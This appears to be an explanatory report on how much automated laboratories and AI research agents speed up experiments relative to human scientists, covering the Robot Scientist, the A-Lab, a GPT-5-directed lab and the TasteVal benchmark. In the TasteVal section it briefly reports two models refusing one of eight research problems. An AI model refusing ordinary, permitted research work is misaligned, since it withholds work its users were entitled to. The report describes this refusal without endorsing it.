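expected cost = price of this experiment + average price of a later one × expected number of later ones

Suppose a gene could have any one of eight functions, all equally likely, and later experiments cost £10 each. A £1 experiment can confirm or rule out just one function. There is a 7/8 chance that it leaves seven functions, which take about three more experiments to separate, so the expected total cost is £1 + 7/8 × 3 × £10, or about £27. A £3 experiment that splits the eight functions in half leaves four, which take two more experiments to separate, so the total is £23 and the system would choose this experiment.

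This strategy reached the same accuracy for a third of the cost of always choosing the cheapest experiment and a hundredth of the cost of choosing at random. Most of the hundredfold saving probably came from avoiding expensive chemicals. The plots in *The Robot Scientist Project* cover only five rounds, so needing fewer rounds could explain at most a fivefold saving.

King and colleagues found the system competitive with people, and they later reported that it was as good as the best human scientists tested. The hundredfold saving therefore disappears when the system is compared with those scientists. The task was also small, and the answers were already known. The model covered about ten chemical reactions, a technician still had to carry out some steps, and about 25% of the growth readings were wrong.

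### Fifty chemists against a planner

Shields, Stevens and colleagues (2021) made a more detailed comparison with people in *Bayesian reaction optimization as a tool for chemical synthesis*. They turned a real reaction into an online game in which players chose a base, a ligand (a molecule that attaches to the metal catalyst), a solvent, a concentration and a temperature. The chemists had already run all 1,728 combinations in the laboratory, so every choice returned a measured yield.

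The 50 players were engineers and chemists from the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb, and students, postdoctoral researchers and faculty from four universities. They could run five experiments a "day" for up to 20 days, 100 in all, and could stop whenever they thought they had found the best conditions. They could use their knowledge of chemistry but could not look anything up. The planner played 50 times under the same limits, starting each time with five random experiments.

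Adesiji and colleagues report that people made better choices at first, with best yields about 15% higher than the planner's after five experiments. By the 15th experiment, the planner's average had overtaken theirs, and its lead was statistically clear after the 25th. The planner typically reached the highest yield within 50 experiments, which covered less than 3% of the possible combinations.

Every run of the planner found the highest yield. Of the 50 players, 28 came within 1% of it and 32 within 5%. Adesiji and colleagues state in their review that none of the experts found the optimum, which is hard to reconcile with these counts. The three best combinations all used a ligand that chemists seldom choose for this kind of reaction, and Shields and colleagues suggest that the players may have favoured more familiar ones.

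Some players missed the best yield because they stopped too soon. To allow for this, Shields and colleagues calculated two limits for the average player's performance. The lower limit assumes that players who stopped would never have improved, and the upper limit assumes that they would all have reached 100% the next day. The planner clearly beat the lower limit, but its results were not significantly different from the upper one. The average player's true performance lies somewhere between the two, and part of the planner's advantage came from continuing when some players had stopped.

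Shields and colleagues also started the planner from the players' first five choices instead of random ones. This gave it a better start, but its progress afterwards was mostly the same. An expert's knowledge may save only a few experiments when a planner can learn the same things within two or three rounds.

But the game was easier than much real chemistry. In the *Peer Review File* (2021) published with the study, a referee objected that all the test reactions used palladium and none had more than 4,000 possible combinations, while chemists often face millions. The tests varied at most five things at once. The published version added two other kinds of reaction, which the team optimised in the laboratory, but the chemists did not compete on those.

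### What the factor becomes against people

Most published factors measure how many times fewer experiments a planner needs than random choice, which no expert would use. Dividing that factor by the same factor for an expert gives how many times fewer experiments the planner needs than the expert.

Few studies have measured how well experts choose experiments. The review includes two comparisons with human choice, and only one of them tests a planner. In that simulated search for the best temperature at which to make a material, people needed 13 or 14 trials and the planner needed ten, a factor of about 1.3. People can picture the whole curve when there is only one variable, so this may be close to the smallest gain a planner can offer.

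In the other comparison, on the battery electrolytes that Clio searched, random choice was apparently 1.3 times as fast as a person. Since the planner was six times as fast as random choice, it would be nearly eight times as fast as the person. But Dave and colleagues themselves estimated a factor of only about 3 against the kind of coarse grid a person might run, so a speedup over "a person" means little without knowing how that person chooses experiments.

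Shields and colleagues don't give a single acceleration factor for the planner over the chemists, and an average would be misleading because some players never reached the target. For those who did, a sixfold advantage for the planner looks unlikely. Even against a player who used all 100 experiments, the planner would have had to reach the target within 17, and by then it had only just overtaken the average player.

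Limited evidence from comparisons with people suggests that planners reduce the number of experiments needed by a factor of about 1 to 3. A factor of 3 is about 1.6 doublings and a factor of 1.3 is only 0.4, compared with 2.6 for the median factor of 6. The planner's more dependable advantage in the chemistry game was consistency, since all of its runs came within 1% of the best yield, while 22 of the 50 players failed to.

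A planner may have a larger advantage over ordinary practice than over careful experts. Chemists most often change one variable at a time, according to *Synergizing chemical and AI communities for advancing laboratories of the future* (2025), and this can miss changes that help only when made together. Suppose a reaction yields 50% in solvent A at a low temperature. Heating it lowers the yield to 40%, and switching to solvent B at the low temperature lowers it to 45%, so the chemist keeps the original conditions and never tries solvent B at the high temperature, which would yield 80%.

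Engineers who plan their experiments systematically are harder to beat. *When Less is More* (2025) describes a materials project in which experienced engineers had run 25 experiments in batches of ten, seven and eight. The team gave a Bayesian planner the same batches and expected it to do at least as well. Their first models included additional features based on expert knowledge and failed, possibly because each feature gave the model more to learn from only 25 results. The team then simplified the problem step by step.

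None of these factors includes the choices people make before the planner starts, such as the solvents and ranges that Clio's team set. In the two extra reactions that Shields and colleagues optimised, chemists drew up the list of possible conditions from experience. The planner can't find the best solvent if the chemists leave it off the list. If they list only sensible solvents, even random choice will do fairly well.

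### Information per unit of cost

An acceleration factor gives no credit for a failed experiment that taught the laboratory something. In the temperature example, the run at 120 °C produced a poor yield, but it also told the chemist that hotter was not better. *Return on Experiment* (2026), a preprint that has not been through peer review, proposes a measure that would count this:

*RoE* = Δ*I* / *C*

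Δ*I* is the information gained, for example how much the model's uncertainty falls on average across all possible experiments. *C* is the cost, which can include time, chemicals, money, environmental damage and the planner's computing. A laboratory can report the return separately for each cost or for a weighted sum of them.

After the chemist's first two experiments, the model's variance (the uncertainty squared) averaged 128 over the five temperatures. Testing 120 °C reduced it by 55, to 73, whereas testing 80 °C would have reduced it by 45, to 83. If each run takes an hour, 120 °C is the better choice. But if the 120 °C run takes two hours, it reduces the variance by only 28 per hour, compared with 45 for 80 °C, so 80 °C is better.

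The score is only as reliable as the model's uncertainty estimates. If the model is overconfident, its estimated uncertainty can drop sharply even when it has learned almost nothing. The preprint therefore requires laboratories to show that these estimates match the model's actual errors before anyone interprets the score. Even when they match, experiments can score well without helping the laboratory reach its goal. For example, a laboratory that wants one good catalyst gains little from more precise predictions about bad ones.

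King and colleagues' system already weighed information against price when it chose yeast experiments in 2004. The preprint proposes that laboratories report the result in a standard way so that others can compare them. But a higher return doesn't necessarily mean better choices, because halving the cost of every experiment doubles the return even if the planner picks the same ones. To compare two planners, a laboratory would have to run both on the same equipment at the same prices, or report the information gained per experiment alongside the return.

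## How much time do automated laboratories save by running experiments faster?

In the few comparisons between people and planning software, people needed about one to three times as many experiments as the software. The people who run automated laboratories report much larger gains from faster execution, sometimes close to a hundredfold. Most of their figures describe throughput, which can rise a hundredfold even if each experiment takes as long as before.

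### Where the time goes

The time for one experiment has five parts:

time per experiment = preparation + reaction or growth + measurement + analysis + idle time

Idle time is any time a sample spends waiting for a person or a machine.

The A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes inorganic powders, is a useful example because its team published the timing of most steps in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023). A robot weighs out the ingredients and a mixer blends them for nine minutes. A furnace heats the sample to 300 °C at 2 °C a minute, which takes over two hours, then heats it faster to its final temperature and holds it there for four hours. Once the sample has cooled, robots grind it and load it into an X-ray instrument for an eight-minute scan. Software then works out what the sample contains.

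Robots mainly shorten the preparation and idle time. They can't shorten the four hours in the furnace or make yeast grow faster. Software can speed up the analysis if its results are correct.

King, Peter and Courtney point out in an essay on robot scientists for the OECD that people who work eight hours a day, five days a week, use their laboratory only about 25% of the time. A sample that comes out of the furnace at 6 pm on Friday waits 63 hours for a chemist who returns at 9 am on Monday. A robot that works no faster than a person but runs around the clock can do about four times as much in a week.

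Running experiments side by side can save much more:

throughput = experiments in progress / time each one takes

The A-Lab has four furnaces that hold eight samples each. If heating and cooling take a day, it can finish 32 samples a day, but each result still takes at least a day. In practice it averaged 21 samples a day.

### Thousands of yeast cultures at once

Adam, a robot that grew out of the 2004 project on choosing yeast experiments by price, depended heavily on running experiments in parallel. Its builders finished installing it at the end of 2005, according to *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*. Biologists knew that yeast must have certain enzymes but had not yet identified the genes for them, and Adam looked for those genes. It formed hypotheses, chose yeast strains and growth conditions to test them, and measured each culture every 20 minutes for several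 days.

King, Peter and Courtney put Adam's output at over 100 new experiments and 10,000 measurements a day. *Representation of research hypotheses*, an earlier paper by Adam's developers, gives about 1,000 experiments and over 200,000 observations a day. The larger figures describe Adam's capacity, which may explain the difference. They are consistent with each other if each experiment lasts about three days. About 3,000 cultures would then be growing at once, and measuring each one 72 times a day would give 216,000 observations.

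Without a robot, a person would have to measure two or three cultures every second, day and night, to keep up with 3,000 growing at once. A person would have to design a different experiment with fewer readings, so there is no sensible figure for how many times faster Adam was. People repeated some of the work by hand to check it, and *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, a 2026 review, reports that they confirmed Adam's conclusions.

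Genesis, a later robot planned at Chalmers University in Sweden, would take the same approach further. Its designers want it to have 10,000 miniature fermenters, compared with about ten in a traditional laboratory. That would increase throughput a thousandfold without making any cell grow faster.

Adam's successor, Eve, works on early drug discovery and saves time partly by choosing better experiments. It tests every compound in a collection, retests the promising ones, and then fits a statistical model that predicts a compound's activity from its structure. The model helps Eve choose further compounds to test. One system does all three jobs, so nobody has to move the work between sets of equipment.

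King, Peter and Courtney report that choosing compounds this way usually saves time and material compared with testing the whole collection. They give neither Eve's daily output nor a comparison with a human team, so their account can't be used to estimate how much time Eve saves by running experiments faster. They consider Eve's most significant discovery to be that triclosan, an antimicrobial once common in toothpaste, blocks an essential mechanism in malaria parasites.

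### The mobile chemist

The clearest comparison with manual work comes from a robot that moves around a laboratory and uses its instruments much as a person would. In *A mobile robotic chemist*, Burger, Maffettone, Gusev and colleagues (2020) used it to look for better photocatalysts, materials that use light to produce hydrogen from water. A Bayesian planner chose batches of mixtures with ten variables. The robot completed 688 experiments in eight days, or 86 a day, and found mixtures six times as active as the ones it started with.

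Andrew Cooper, who led the project, said in Science Focus' *Meet KUKA, the robot that's tackling chemistry's biggest challenges* that his group had previously done one such experiment a day by hand. On that basis, the robot was 86 times faster, or 76 times faster including the day needed to set it up. But Cooper was describing the group's usual pace, and a chemist in a hurry could probably have prepared several samples at once.

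The sixfold improvement is from the starting mixtures to the best ones, so it doesn't show how many experiments the planner saved. If the planner outperformed people by a factor of 1.3 to 3, as in the searches discussed earlier, choosing experiments would account for only 6% to 20% of the total speed-up on the logarithmic scale.

The robot's choice of experiments could also have reduced its speed advantage. Running 688 experiments by hand would take nearly two years, so a chemist would have picked far fewer and thought harder about each one. If 100 careful experiments had been enough, the chemist would have finished in 100 days. The robot would then have reached the goal about 12 times faster than the chemist, although it ran experiments 86 times faster.

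### How much the A-Lab's choices added

The A-Lab started with 57 target compounds that calculations predicted to be stable or nearly stable. It tested 353 recipes in 17 days and made 36 of the targets. Its software chose recipes in two ways, and the results show how much each contributed.

For each target, a model trained on 33,343 published procedures suggested up to five initial recipes, mostly by choosing the ingredients used to make the most similar known material. If none of these recipes produced a sample containing more than half target material, a second program used the A-Lab's own results to choose new ones. This program recorded which pairs of substances had reacted and avoided pairs that were unlikely to lead to the target, such as those that formed a stable by-product with too little energy left to turn into it.

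| Outcome | Targets |
|---|---|
| Made with one of the initial recipes | 30 |
| Made only after the software chose new recipes | 6 |
| Unclear from the X-ray scan | 4 |
| Not made | 17 |

Learning from its own experiments therefore raised the number of targets the A-Lab made from 30 to 36. It also improved the yield of three targets the lab had already made. At most 285 of the 353 experiments used the initial recipes, so at least 68 came from the second program, or at least 11 for each additional target. The first stage needed fewer than ten experiments for each target it made, but it had the easier targets.

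Choosing well may still have been important despite the 30 early successes. The initial recipes drew on experiments that chemists had published over many years, yet only 30% of all the recipes tested produced their target. The second program also avoided some experiments, which aren't counted in the total of 353. When different ingredients led to the same intermediate products, it could skip the rest of that route, which ruled out up to 80% of the possible recipes for some targets.

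Running experiments quickly may have caused the A-Lab to miss some targets. Slow reactions hindered the synthesis of 11 of the 17 failed targets, and the furnace held each sample at its final temperature for only four hours. People obtained two more targets by grinding up some of the failed samples and heating them again at higher temperatures. Regrinding was not among the planning program's options.

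Szymanski and colleagues did not time a human team on the same targets. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (2026) reports that the A-Lab now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, but gives no method for the comparison. At the A-Lab's 2023 rate of 21 samples a day, a chemist working at a hundredth of its speed would make one sample about every five days. That seems slow, since a chemist can also put eight samples in a furnace at once, although the A-Lab may be faster now than it was in 2023.

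### Did the A-Lab identify its products correctly?

The original paper had a bolder title, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. It claimed that the A-Lab had made 41 new materials from 58 targets, or 43 with some human help. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed all 43 and concluded that none was new. It judged that the A-Lab had misidentified most of them and that the rest were already known.

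The A-Lab identified its products from their X-ray scattering patterns. Software adjusts one or more candidate crystal structures until their calculated pattern matches the measured one. The pattern from a mixture of known compounds can also fit the target fairly well. Leeman and colleagues argue that a chemist should first try to explain the pattern with known materials, including leftover ingredients, and claim a new one only if that fails.

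Leeman and colleagues also found a problem with how the atoms were arranged. In many of the predicted crystals, two metals occupy separate positions in a regular order. In a real sample, the same metals often share those positions at random, and chemists may have known that disordered version for years. The database that supplied the targets contains only ordered structures. If the two metals scatter X-rays similarly, the scan may not show which version the laboratory has made. Leeman and colleagues concluded that two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds.

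The A-Lab's team responded in *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026). They reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes, but found the other four inconclusive. They removed one further compound because it had been included in the software's training data by mistake. They also explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science, and the paper's title no longer contains the word. Independent reviewers checked the new analysis.

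Szymanski and colleagues concede the point about novelty in their correction, but the two sides still count successes differently. Szymanski and colleagues count a target as made if the sample contains either the ordered version or a partly disordered one. A sample can meet that standard and still be a compound chemists already knew. They also acknowledge that many samples contained prominent by-products. The corrected result is fair evidence that the A-Lab can make about two chosen compounds a day, but it does not show how fast the A-Lab discovers materials. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a 2026 review, still repeats the original claim of 41 new compounds.

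### When measurement becomes the slow step

At eight minutes a scan, one X-ray instrument could handle 180 samples a day, far more than the A-Lab makes. Interpreting the scans was the slow step. The A-Lab made its samples in 17 days, but the correction came out more than two years after the paper. Correspondence and peer review probably caused most of that delay, but reliable results still require time for checking.

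Suppose a crystallographer needs half a working day to check each of the 40 reported successes. Checking them all takes 20 working days, or four weeks. If the checking starts after the 17-day run ends, the whole project takes 45 days. Robots that work twice as fast would shorten the project to 36.5 days, making it 1.2 times as fast. Doubling the speed of the checking instead would shorten it to 31 days, making it 1.5 times as fast.

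Mistakes in interpretation can also lead to worse choices of later experiments. If software wrongly reports that a recipe has worked, the planner stops looking for a better one. The A-Lab's team says its automated analysis usually identifies a sample's main component correctly, which is what the planner relies on. Leeman and colleagues don't consider this kind of analysis reliable yet and want better software for it.

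Some measurements are slow however good the software is. Canty, Bennett and colleagues note in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs* that making and purifying a material can take hours, while measuring its properties takes anything from seconds to years. Recording a light spectrum is quick, but learning whether a material survives in open air may take years. During a slow measurement, the planner has to choose several more rounds of experiments without the result or rely on a faster measurement that correlates with the slow one. Like a drug test with low predictive validity, the faster measurement can be a poor predictor of the result, and the correlation can stop holding as the search moves to unfamiliar materials.

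### A laboratory directed by a language model

The planners described so far were specialised programs. In 2025 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks instead used GPT-5, a general-purpose language model, to plan experiments. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes the search for a cheaper way to make a fluorescent protein without living cells. The reactions need DNA, the contents of broken-up bacteria (called lysate), and a mixture of salts, sugars and other chemicals.

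GPT-5 designed plates with 78 mixtures each, and the laboratory tested every mixture four times. Over six months it tested about 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates, or roughly 200 mixtures a day. Protein made with the best mixture cost $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best published method.

Each reaction normally took 20 hours, but there were only six rounds of design in six months, so the work between rounds took up much more of the total time than the reactions did. Plates had to share the machines, and people bought new chemicals, changed stock solutions that were hard to dispense accurately, and improved the lysate and the DNA. The last three rounds together took only two months.

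It is hard to tell how much of the result came from GPT-5's choices, because the largest improvement came in the fourth round, when the team introduced several changes at once. The laboratory started using the better DNA and lysate, and GPT-5 gained access to the internet, data analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. Buntz (2026) also cautions against giving AI all the credit in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*.

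The new mixture cost about $1,280 a litre and made 3.04 grams of protein per litre, compared with $1,676 and 2.4 grams for the published one. About $330 of the roughly $390 saved per litre came from using less lysate and DNA. The standard protocol set the amounts of both, so GPT-5 apparently didn't choose them. Its choices probably account for most of the remaining saving on chemicals and some of the extra protein, though the better lysate may also have helped increase the protein yield.

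OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) states that automated laboratories can run thousands of reactions while a human team might run dozens. That suggests an advantage of about a hundredfold, but nobody measured it in a direct comparison. The team also didn't use the same machines to test mixtures chosen at random or by human experts. The result covers only one protein and one reaction system. When the researchers tried one of the best mixtures on 12 other proteins, it made six of them in amounts large enough to see with a standard laboratory test.

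### Throughput, uptime and precision

Daily totals are a poor way to compare these laboratories, because an experiment means something different in each.

| Laboratory | One experiment | Experiments a day |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | Growing a yeast strain under chosen conditions | 100 to 1,000 |
| Mobile chemist | Testing a photocatalyst mixture | 86 |
| A-Lab | Making a powder from one recipe | 21 |
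| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | Testing a reaction mixture four times | about 200 |

The drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, according to Scientific American, mostly by photographing cells in tiny wells. That is about 15,000 times as many as the A-Lab runs, but the ratio doesn't measure the two labs' relative productivity.

Volk and Abolhasani (2024) proposed a common set of measures to make such comparisons fairer in *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*. A news release from their university, NC State, *Do AI-driven Chemistry Labs Actually Work?*, lists seven: how much guidance the system needs, how long it runs without help, its throughput, its precision, how much material it uses, which conditions it can explore, and how efficiently it searches. Only the last mainly measures how well the system chooses experiments, and it requires a baseline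 such as random choice.

The release describes throughput as how long the system takes to run one experiment. In a laboratory that runs experiments in parallel, this differs from how often an experiment finishes. A-Lab takes more than seven hours to process a sample, but it finishes one every 70 minutes on average. Both numbers are worth reporting because the time per experiment limits how soon the planner can learn from a result, while the time between finished experiments limits how many results it gets.

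A laboratory's top speed matters less if it often stops. A simple way to include this is

useful results per day = experiments per hour × hours running × share of usable results

A robot that runs ten experiments an hour could produce 240 results a day. If it jams at 2 am and nobody resets it until 9 am, it loses seven hours and produces 170. If one in ten of those results is unusable, 153 are left. Scientific American reports that a fault at night at the A-Lab sends an alert to a graduate student, who tries to fix it from bed. The A-Lab's team reports an average fault rate of 3.9% over a year and a half and says people can often repair one station while the others keep working.

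A laboratory needs fewer repeats when its measurements are more precise. Early in the Ginkgo project, repeats of the same mixture on some plates varied by more than 40%. After people changed some of the stock solutions, the typical variation was 17%. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of repeats, so at 40% variation the laboratory would have needed about 5.5 times as many repeats to get an equally precise average.

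Some laboratories get more data from each run. In a flow reactor, chemicals react while moving through a narrow tube. Traditionally, the laboratory sets the conditions, waits for the output to settle and records one result. In a newer method, it changes the conditions gradually and measures continuously, and software matches each reading to the conditions that produced it. If settling takes ten minutes, the old method gives six results an hour, while a sensor that takes a reading every second gives 3,600. Neighbouring readings are nearly identical, so the laboratory doesn't learn 600 times as much. It gains mainly by no longer spending most of its time waiting for the output to settle.

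Monitoring reactions as they happen may also help research on solid materials. The A-Lab is installing a furnace system that does this, whereas its researchers previously saw only the ingredients and the final product. Heating will take as long as before, but researchers could use each run to see where a failed reaction went wrong.

### Splitting the total speed-up

Researchers can divide a laboratory's total speed-up between choosing experiments and carrying them out only if they compare both with human performance. Clio, the electrolyte robot, is the only system described so far whose team estimated both.

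| Laboratory | Faster execution than people | Fewer experiments than people | Share due to choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clio | 1.5 times | 3 times | 73% |
| Mobile chemist | about 86 times | not measured | 6–20% if the planner needs 1.3 to 3 times fewer |
| A-Lab | about 100 times, method unknown | not measured | unknown |
| Adam and Eve | not measured | not measured | unknown |
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | not measured | not measured | unknown |

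The shares for Clio and the mobile chemist differ mainly because people can do Clio's experiments faster by hand. A graduate student can measure the conductivity of many liquids in a day, so a robot saves little time. Cooper's group managed one photocatalysis experiment a day, so a robot that ran batches around the clock could save a lot. Automation therefore speeds up execution most when each experiment takes people a long time or they can't run many side by side.

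Properly separating the speed gained by choosing experiments from the speed gained by carrying them out would require four versions of the same search, with experts and software each choosing experiments for both a human team and a robot. Few laboratories would pay people to repeat hundreds of experiments by hand. Comparing only the choices is much cheaper. Ginkgo could run plates designed by human experts next to plates designed by GPT-5, using the same lysate, DNA and machines, so that any difference in the results would come from the choice of mixtures.

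## How well do AI systems choose experiments compared with human researchers?

The work at Ginkgo did not compare a model's choices with an expert's, but TasteVal does so for AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn had human experts and AI models direct the same coding agent on the same problems, so differences in the results come mainly from which experiments the experts and models chose and what they learned from them.

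### The same coder and the same budget

The test has eight research problems whose solutions are not online. They include choosing training text, training and fine-tuning language models, predicting human preferences and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that future models can't learn the answers in training. Each attempt gets 40 processor-hours and uses the same coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

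The study tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, with six attempts per problem. It compared them with 24 paid experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about their field beforehand, and they were not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each problem, and only the best attempt counted as the expert baseline. The baseline is harder to beat than a typical expert's result because it is the best of about three attempts, while a model's result is an average over six.

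### The compute multiplier on one run

Suppose an expert's best score rises like this, with a naive solution at 0 and the expert's final one at 1 (the figures are invented):

| Processor-hours used | Expert's best score so far |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.85 |
| 40 | 1.00 |

The compute multiplier compares how long the expert and the model took to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's processor-hours / model's processor-hours

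Jaffe and Sherburn compare the model and the expert at the final score of whichever did worse, and they count the one that did worse as having needed all 40 hours. If a model passes the expert's final score of 1.00 after 16 hours and ends at 1.20, its multiplier is 40/16, or 2.5. If another model ends at 0.70, a score the expert reached after 10 hours, its multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25.

Jaffe and Sherburn then take the geometric mean over attempts and problems, so multipliers of 4 on one problem and 0.25 on another average to 1.

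This comparison works badly for models far from the expert's level. A very weak model never reaches the expert's first result, and anything a very strong model achieves beyond the expert's last result isn't counted. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the oldest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Claude Opus 5.0, and convert the results into expert units. The conversion rates are estimates and vary up to ninefold between problems. Comparing every model directly with the experts instead gave about the same recent growth rate.

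### The best model against the best expert

| | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| Best human attempt | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
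| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 needs less than half the best expert's processor time to reach the same score, and it is the only model in the table whose whole interval is above 1. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, which is within the range of 1 to 3 that comparisons with people suggested for laboratory planners, although those comparisons counted experiments instead of processor time.

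The interval is wide because there are only eight problems, and a model's multipliers on different problems can differ by orders of magnitude. It also doesn't account for the chance that another 24 experts would have done better or worse, because the calculation treats the expert attempts as fixed. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight problems, but dropping that problem from the whole comparison hardly changes the result (2.25 for Opus 5.5).

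The models were also far cheaper. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including processor time, and an expert's attempt cost $9,123.

A compute multiplier does not include the time people spend away from the job. The median model attempt took 48 hours from start to finish, or two days. The median expert worked for 67 hours, which is more than eight working days at eight hours a day. As with laboratory robots, some of AI's speed comes from working through the night rather than from better choices of experiments.

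### Why speed grew faster than quality

The compute multiplier of the best models doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since then (95% interval 1.7–5.0). The final score has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no similar acceleration.

Both trends come from the same attempts. They differ because progress on a problem usually slows down, so a small improvement in the final score can be worth many hours of work. In the invented example above, raising the final score from 0.70 to 0.85 doubles the model's multiplier from 0.25 to 0.5. Raising the score to 1.00 doubles the multiplier again, although each step improves the score by only about a fifth.

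The real results follow the same pattern. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose about eightfold, while the final score rose 1.6-fold. GPT-5.2's multiplier of 0.28 means the experts matched its final results after roughly 11 of their 40 hours. Less than half of their total improvement came in the other 29 hours.

"Twice as fast" here means using half the processor time to reach a result that an expert can also reach. It doesn't mean that the result is twice as good, or that people could not have found it.

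The trend in time saved is more relevant if AI companies mostly need results that their researchers would have reached anyway, while the slower trend in the final score is more relevant if they need much better solutions than their researchers can find.

Opus 5.5's advantage does not depend much on the 40-hour limit. When Jaffe and Sherburn cut all attempts off at earlier points, from 10 hours onwards, its multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4. But they have no results beyond 40 hours, and research projects at AI companies can last for months.

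### How models and experts work

The best human attempts proposed about 49 experiments each, and Opus 5.5 proposed about 24. These counts aren't directly comparable because one proposal can contain several training runs. Fable 5.1, for example, often bundled runs together, while people usually changed one thing at a time. Processor time is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on how runs are grouped into experiments. A researcher who answers a question with a short run instead of a long one also does better on this measure.

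People were better than Fable 5.1 at judging whether an improvement was real. In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much the score varied between repeats of the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, and it seldom gave up on an idea before the run had finished unless there was a bug. These habits may do more harm than the test shows, because Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with little noise in the scores.

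The experts had more trouble than Opus 5.5 describing experiments to the coding agent. A monitoring program rejected nearly six of their proposals per attempt, compared with about one every two attempts for Opus 5.5. Most of the experts' rejected proposals left out details. Rejections used no processor time and became much rarer as the experts gained practice, so they probably explain little of the gap.

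Newer models are better at making progress late in an attempt. 43% of Fable 5.1's attempts improved further after 30 hours, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. Older models such as o1 often found one working solution and then spent the remaining time adjusting its settings.

### No invented methods

To see how original the models' solutions were, Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 of them into four classes. "Tuned" solutions follow a known recipe with adjusted settings. "Composed" solutions combine published parts in an unpublished combination. "Modified" solutions change the structure of at least one part, and "invented" solutions contain a part that is not in the literature.

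None of the 540 solutions was invented, and neither were any of about 1,600 other experiments, including failed ones, from the most successful attempts. Composed and modified solutions became more common as the compute multiplier rose, and models before GPT-5.6 Sol rarely produced modified ones.

The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their final solutions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified, which is not evidence that people are more original than AI. According to the labels, nobody needed a new method to do well on these problems in 40 hours, so the test can't be used to determine which models could find one. The labels may be wrong in places, because an AI model assigned them and could have missed an obscure paper or mistaken a new idea for an old one.

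### Predicting results and thinking for longer

A researcher who can predict the outcome of an experiment doesn't have to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well models make such predictions on 1,173 experiments from four of the problems. Each model was given a description of the next experiment and the scores of earlier ones in the same attempt, and had to predict its score.

Each error was divided by the typical change between earlier scores. Guessing that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because repeating the same experiment gives slightly different scores. The best models had closed about half of the gap between these two figures, which puts their error at about 0.41. If the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of the gap by October 2030.

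Models' predictions of experimental results have improved more slowly than the compute multiplier. A model can be a good researcher without precise forecasts, since it only needs to know which of several experiments is likely to help most. The experts did not make predictions, so this part of the test doesn't show whether models forecast results better than people.

Thinking for longer also helps. Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting, 0.97 at the medium setting and 1.29 at the highest. In another version, the model had to keep thinking between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It often read more of the literature, predicted results in numbers and decided in advance when to stop a run. On the six problems in this comparison, it was 1.38 times as efficient as at the highest ordinary setting and cost 53% more.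 The interval for that ratio of efficiencies runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra gain could be due to chance.

The same model needed less than half as much processor time at its highest thinking setting as at its lowest, so thinking replaced some experiment compute on these problems. Whether it can do so more generally is debated, and nobody has shown that it would work as well when the experiments are close in size to the largest training runs.

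A program built around the model can also help it choose experiments. *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI research system that keeps a library of lessons from its own experiments. Each lesson records what happened, the conditions under which the lesson applies and what it implies for later choices. Before running a full experiment, the system checks if these lessons are enough to decide whether to pursue, change or drop the idea. If they aren't, it runs a pilot of at most two minutes that addresses only the question the lessons leave open.

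On 25 machine-learning topics, the system scored 0.674 out of 1, compared with 0.596 for the best rival system using the same underlying model. It also used 11.4% fewer tokens. Its score fell to 0.565 without pilot experiments and to 0.506 without its library of past experiments. An AI model graded the work, and half of the score depends on whether the conclusions match the results. Wei and colleagues don't report how many full experiments the system avoided or how much processor time it saved, and they didn't compare it with people. Their results suggest that remembering past experiments and running pilots improve automated research, but don't show how much they speed it up.

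### Working without a known score

In most of TasteVal, researchers can see how well each solution scores on practice data that closely resembles the final test, but researchers at AI companies often have to work out how to measure progress themselves. Jaffe and Sherburn made harder versions of four problems, in which the models got neither the scoring rule nor the practice data.

| | Multiplier with the score visible | Multiplier with the score hidden |
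|---|---|---|
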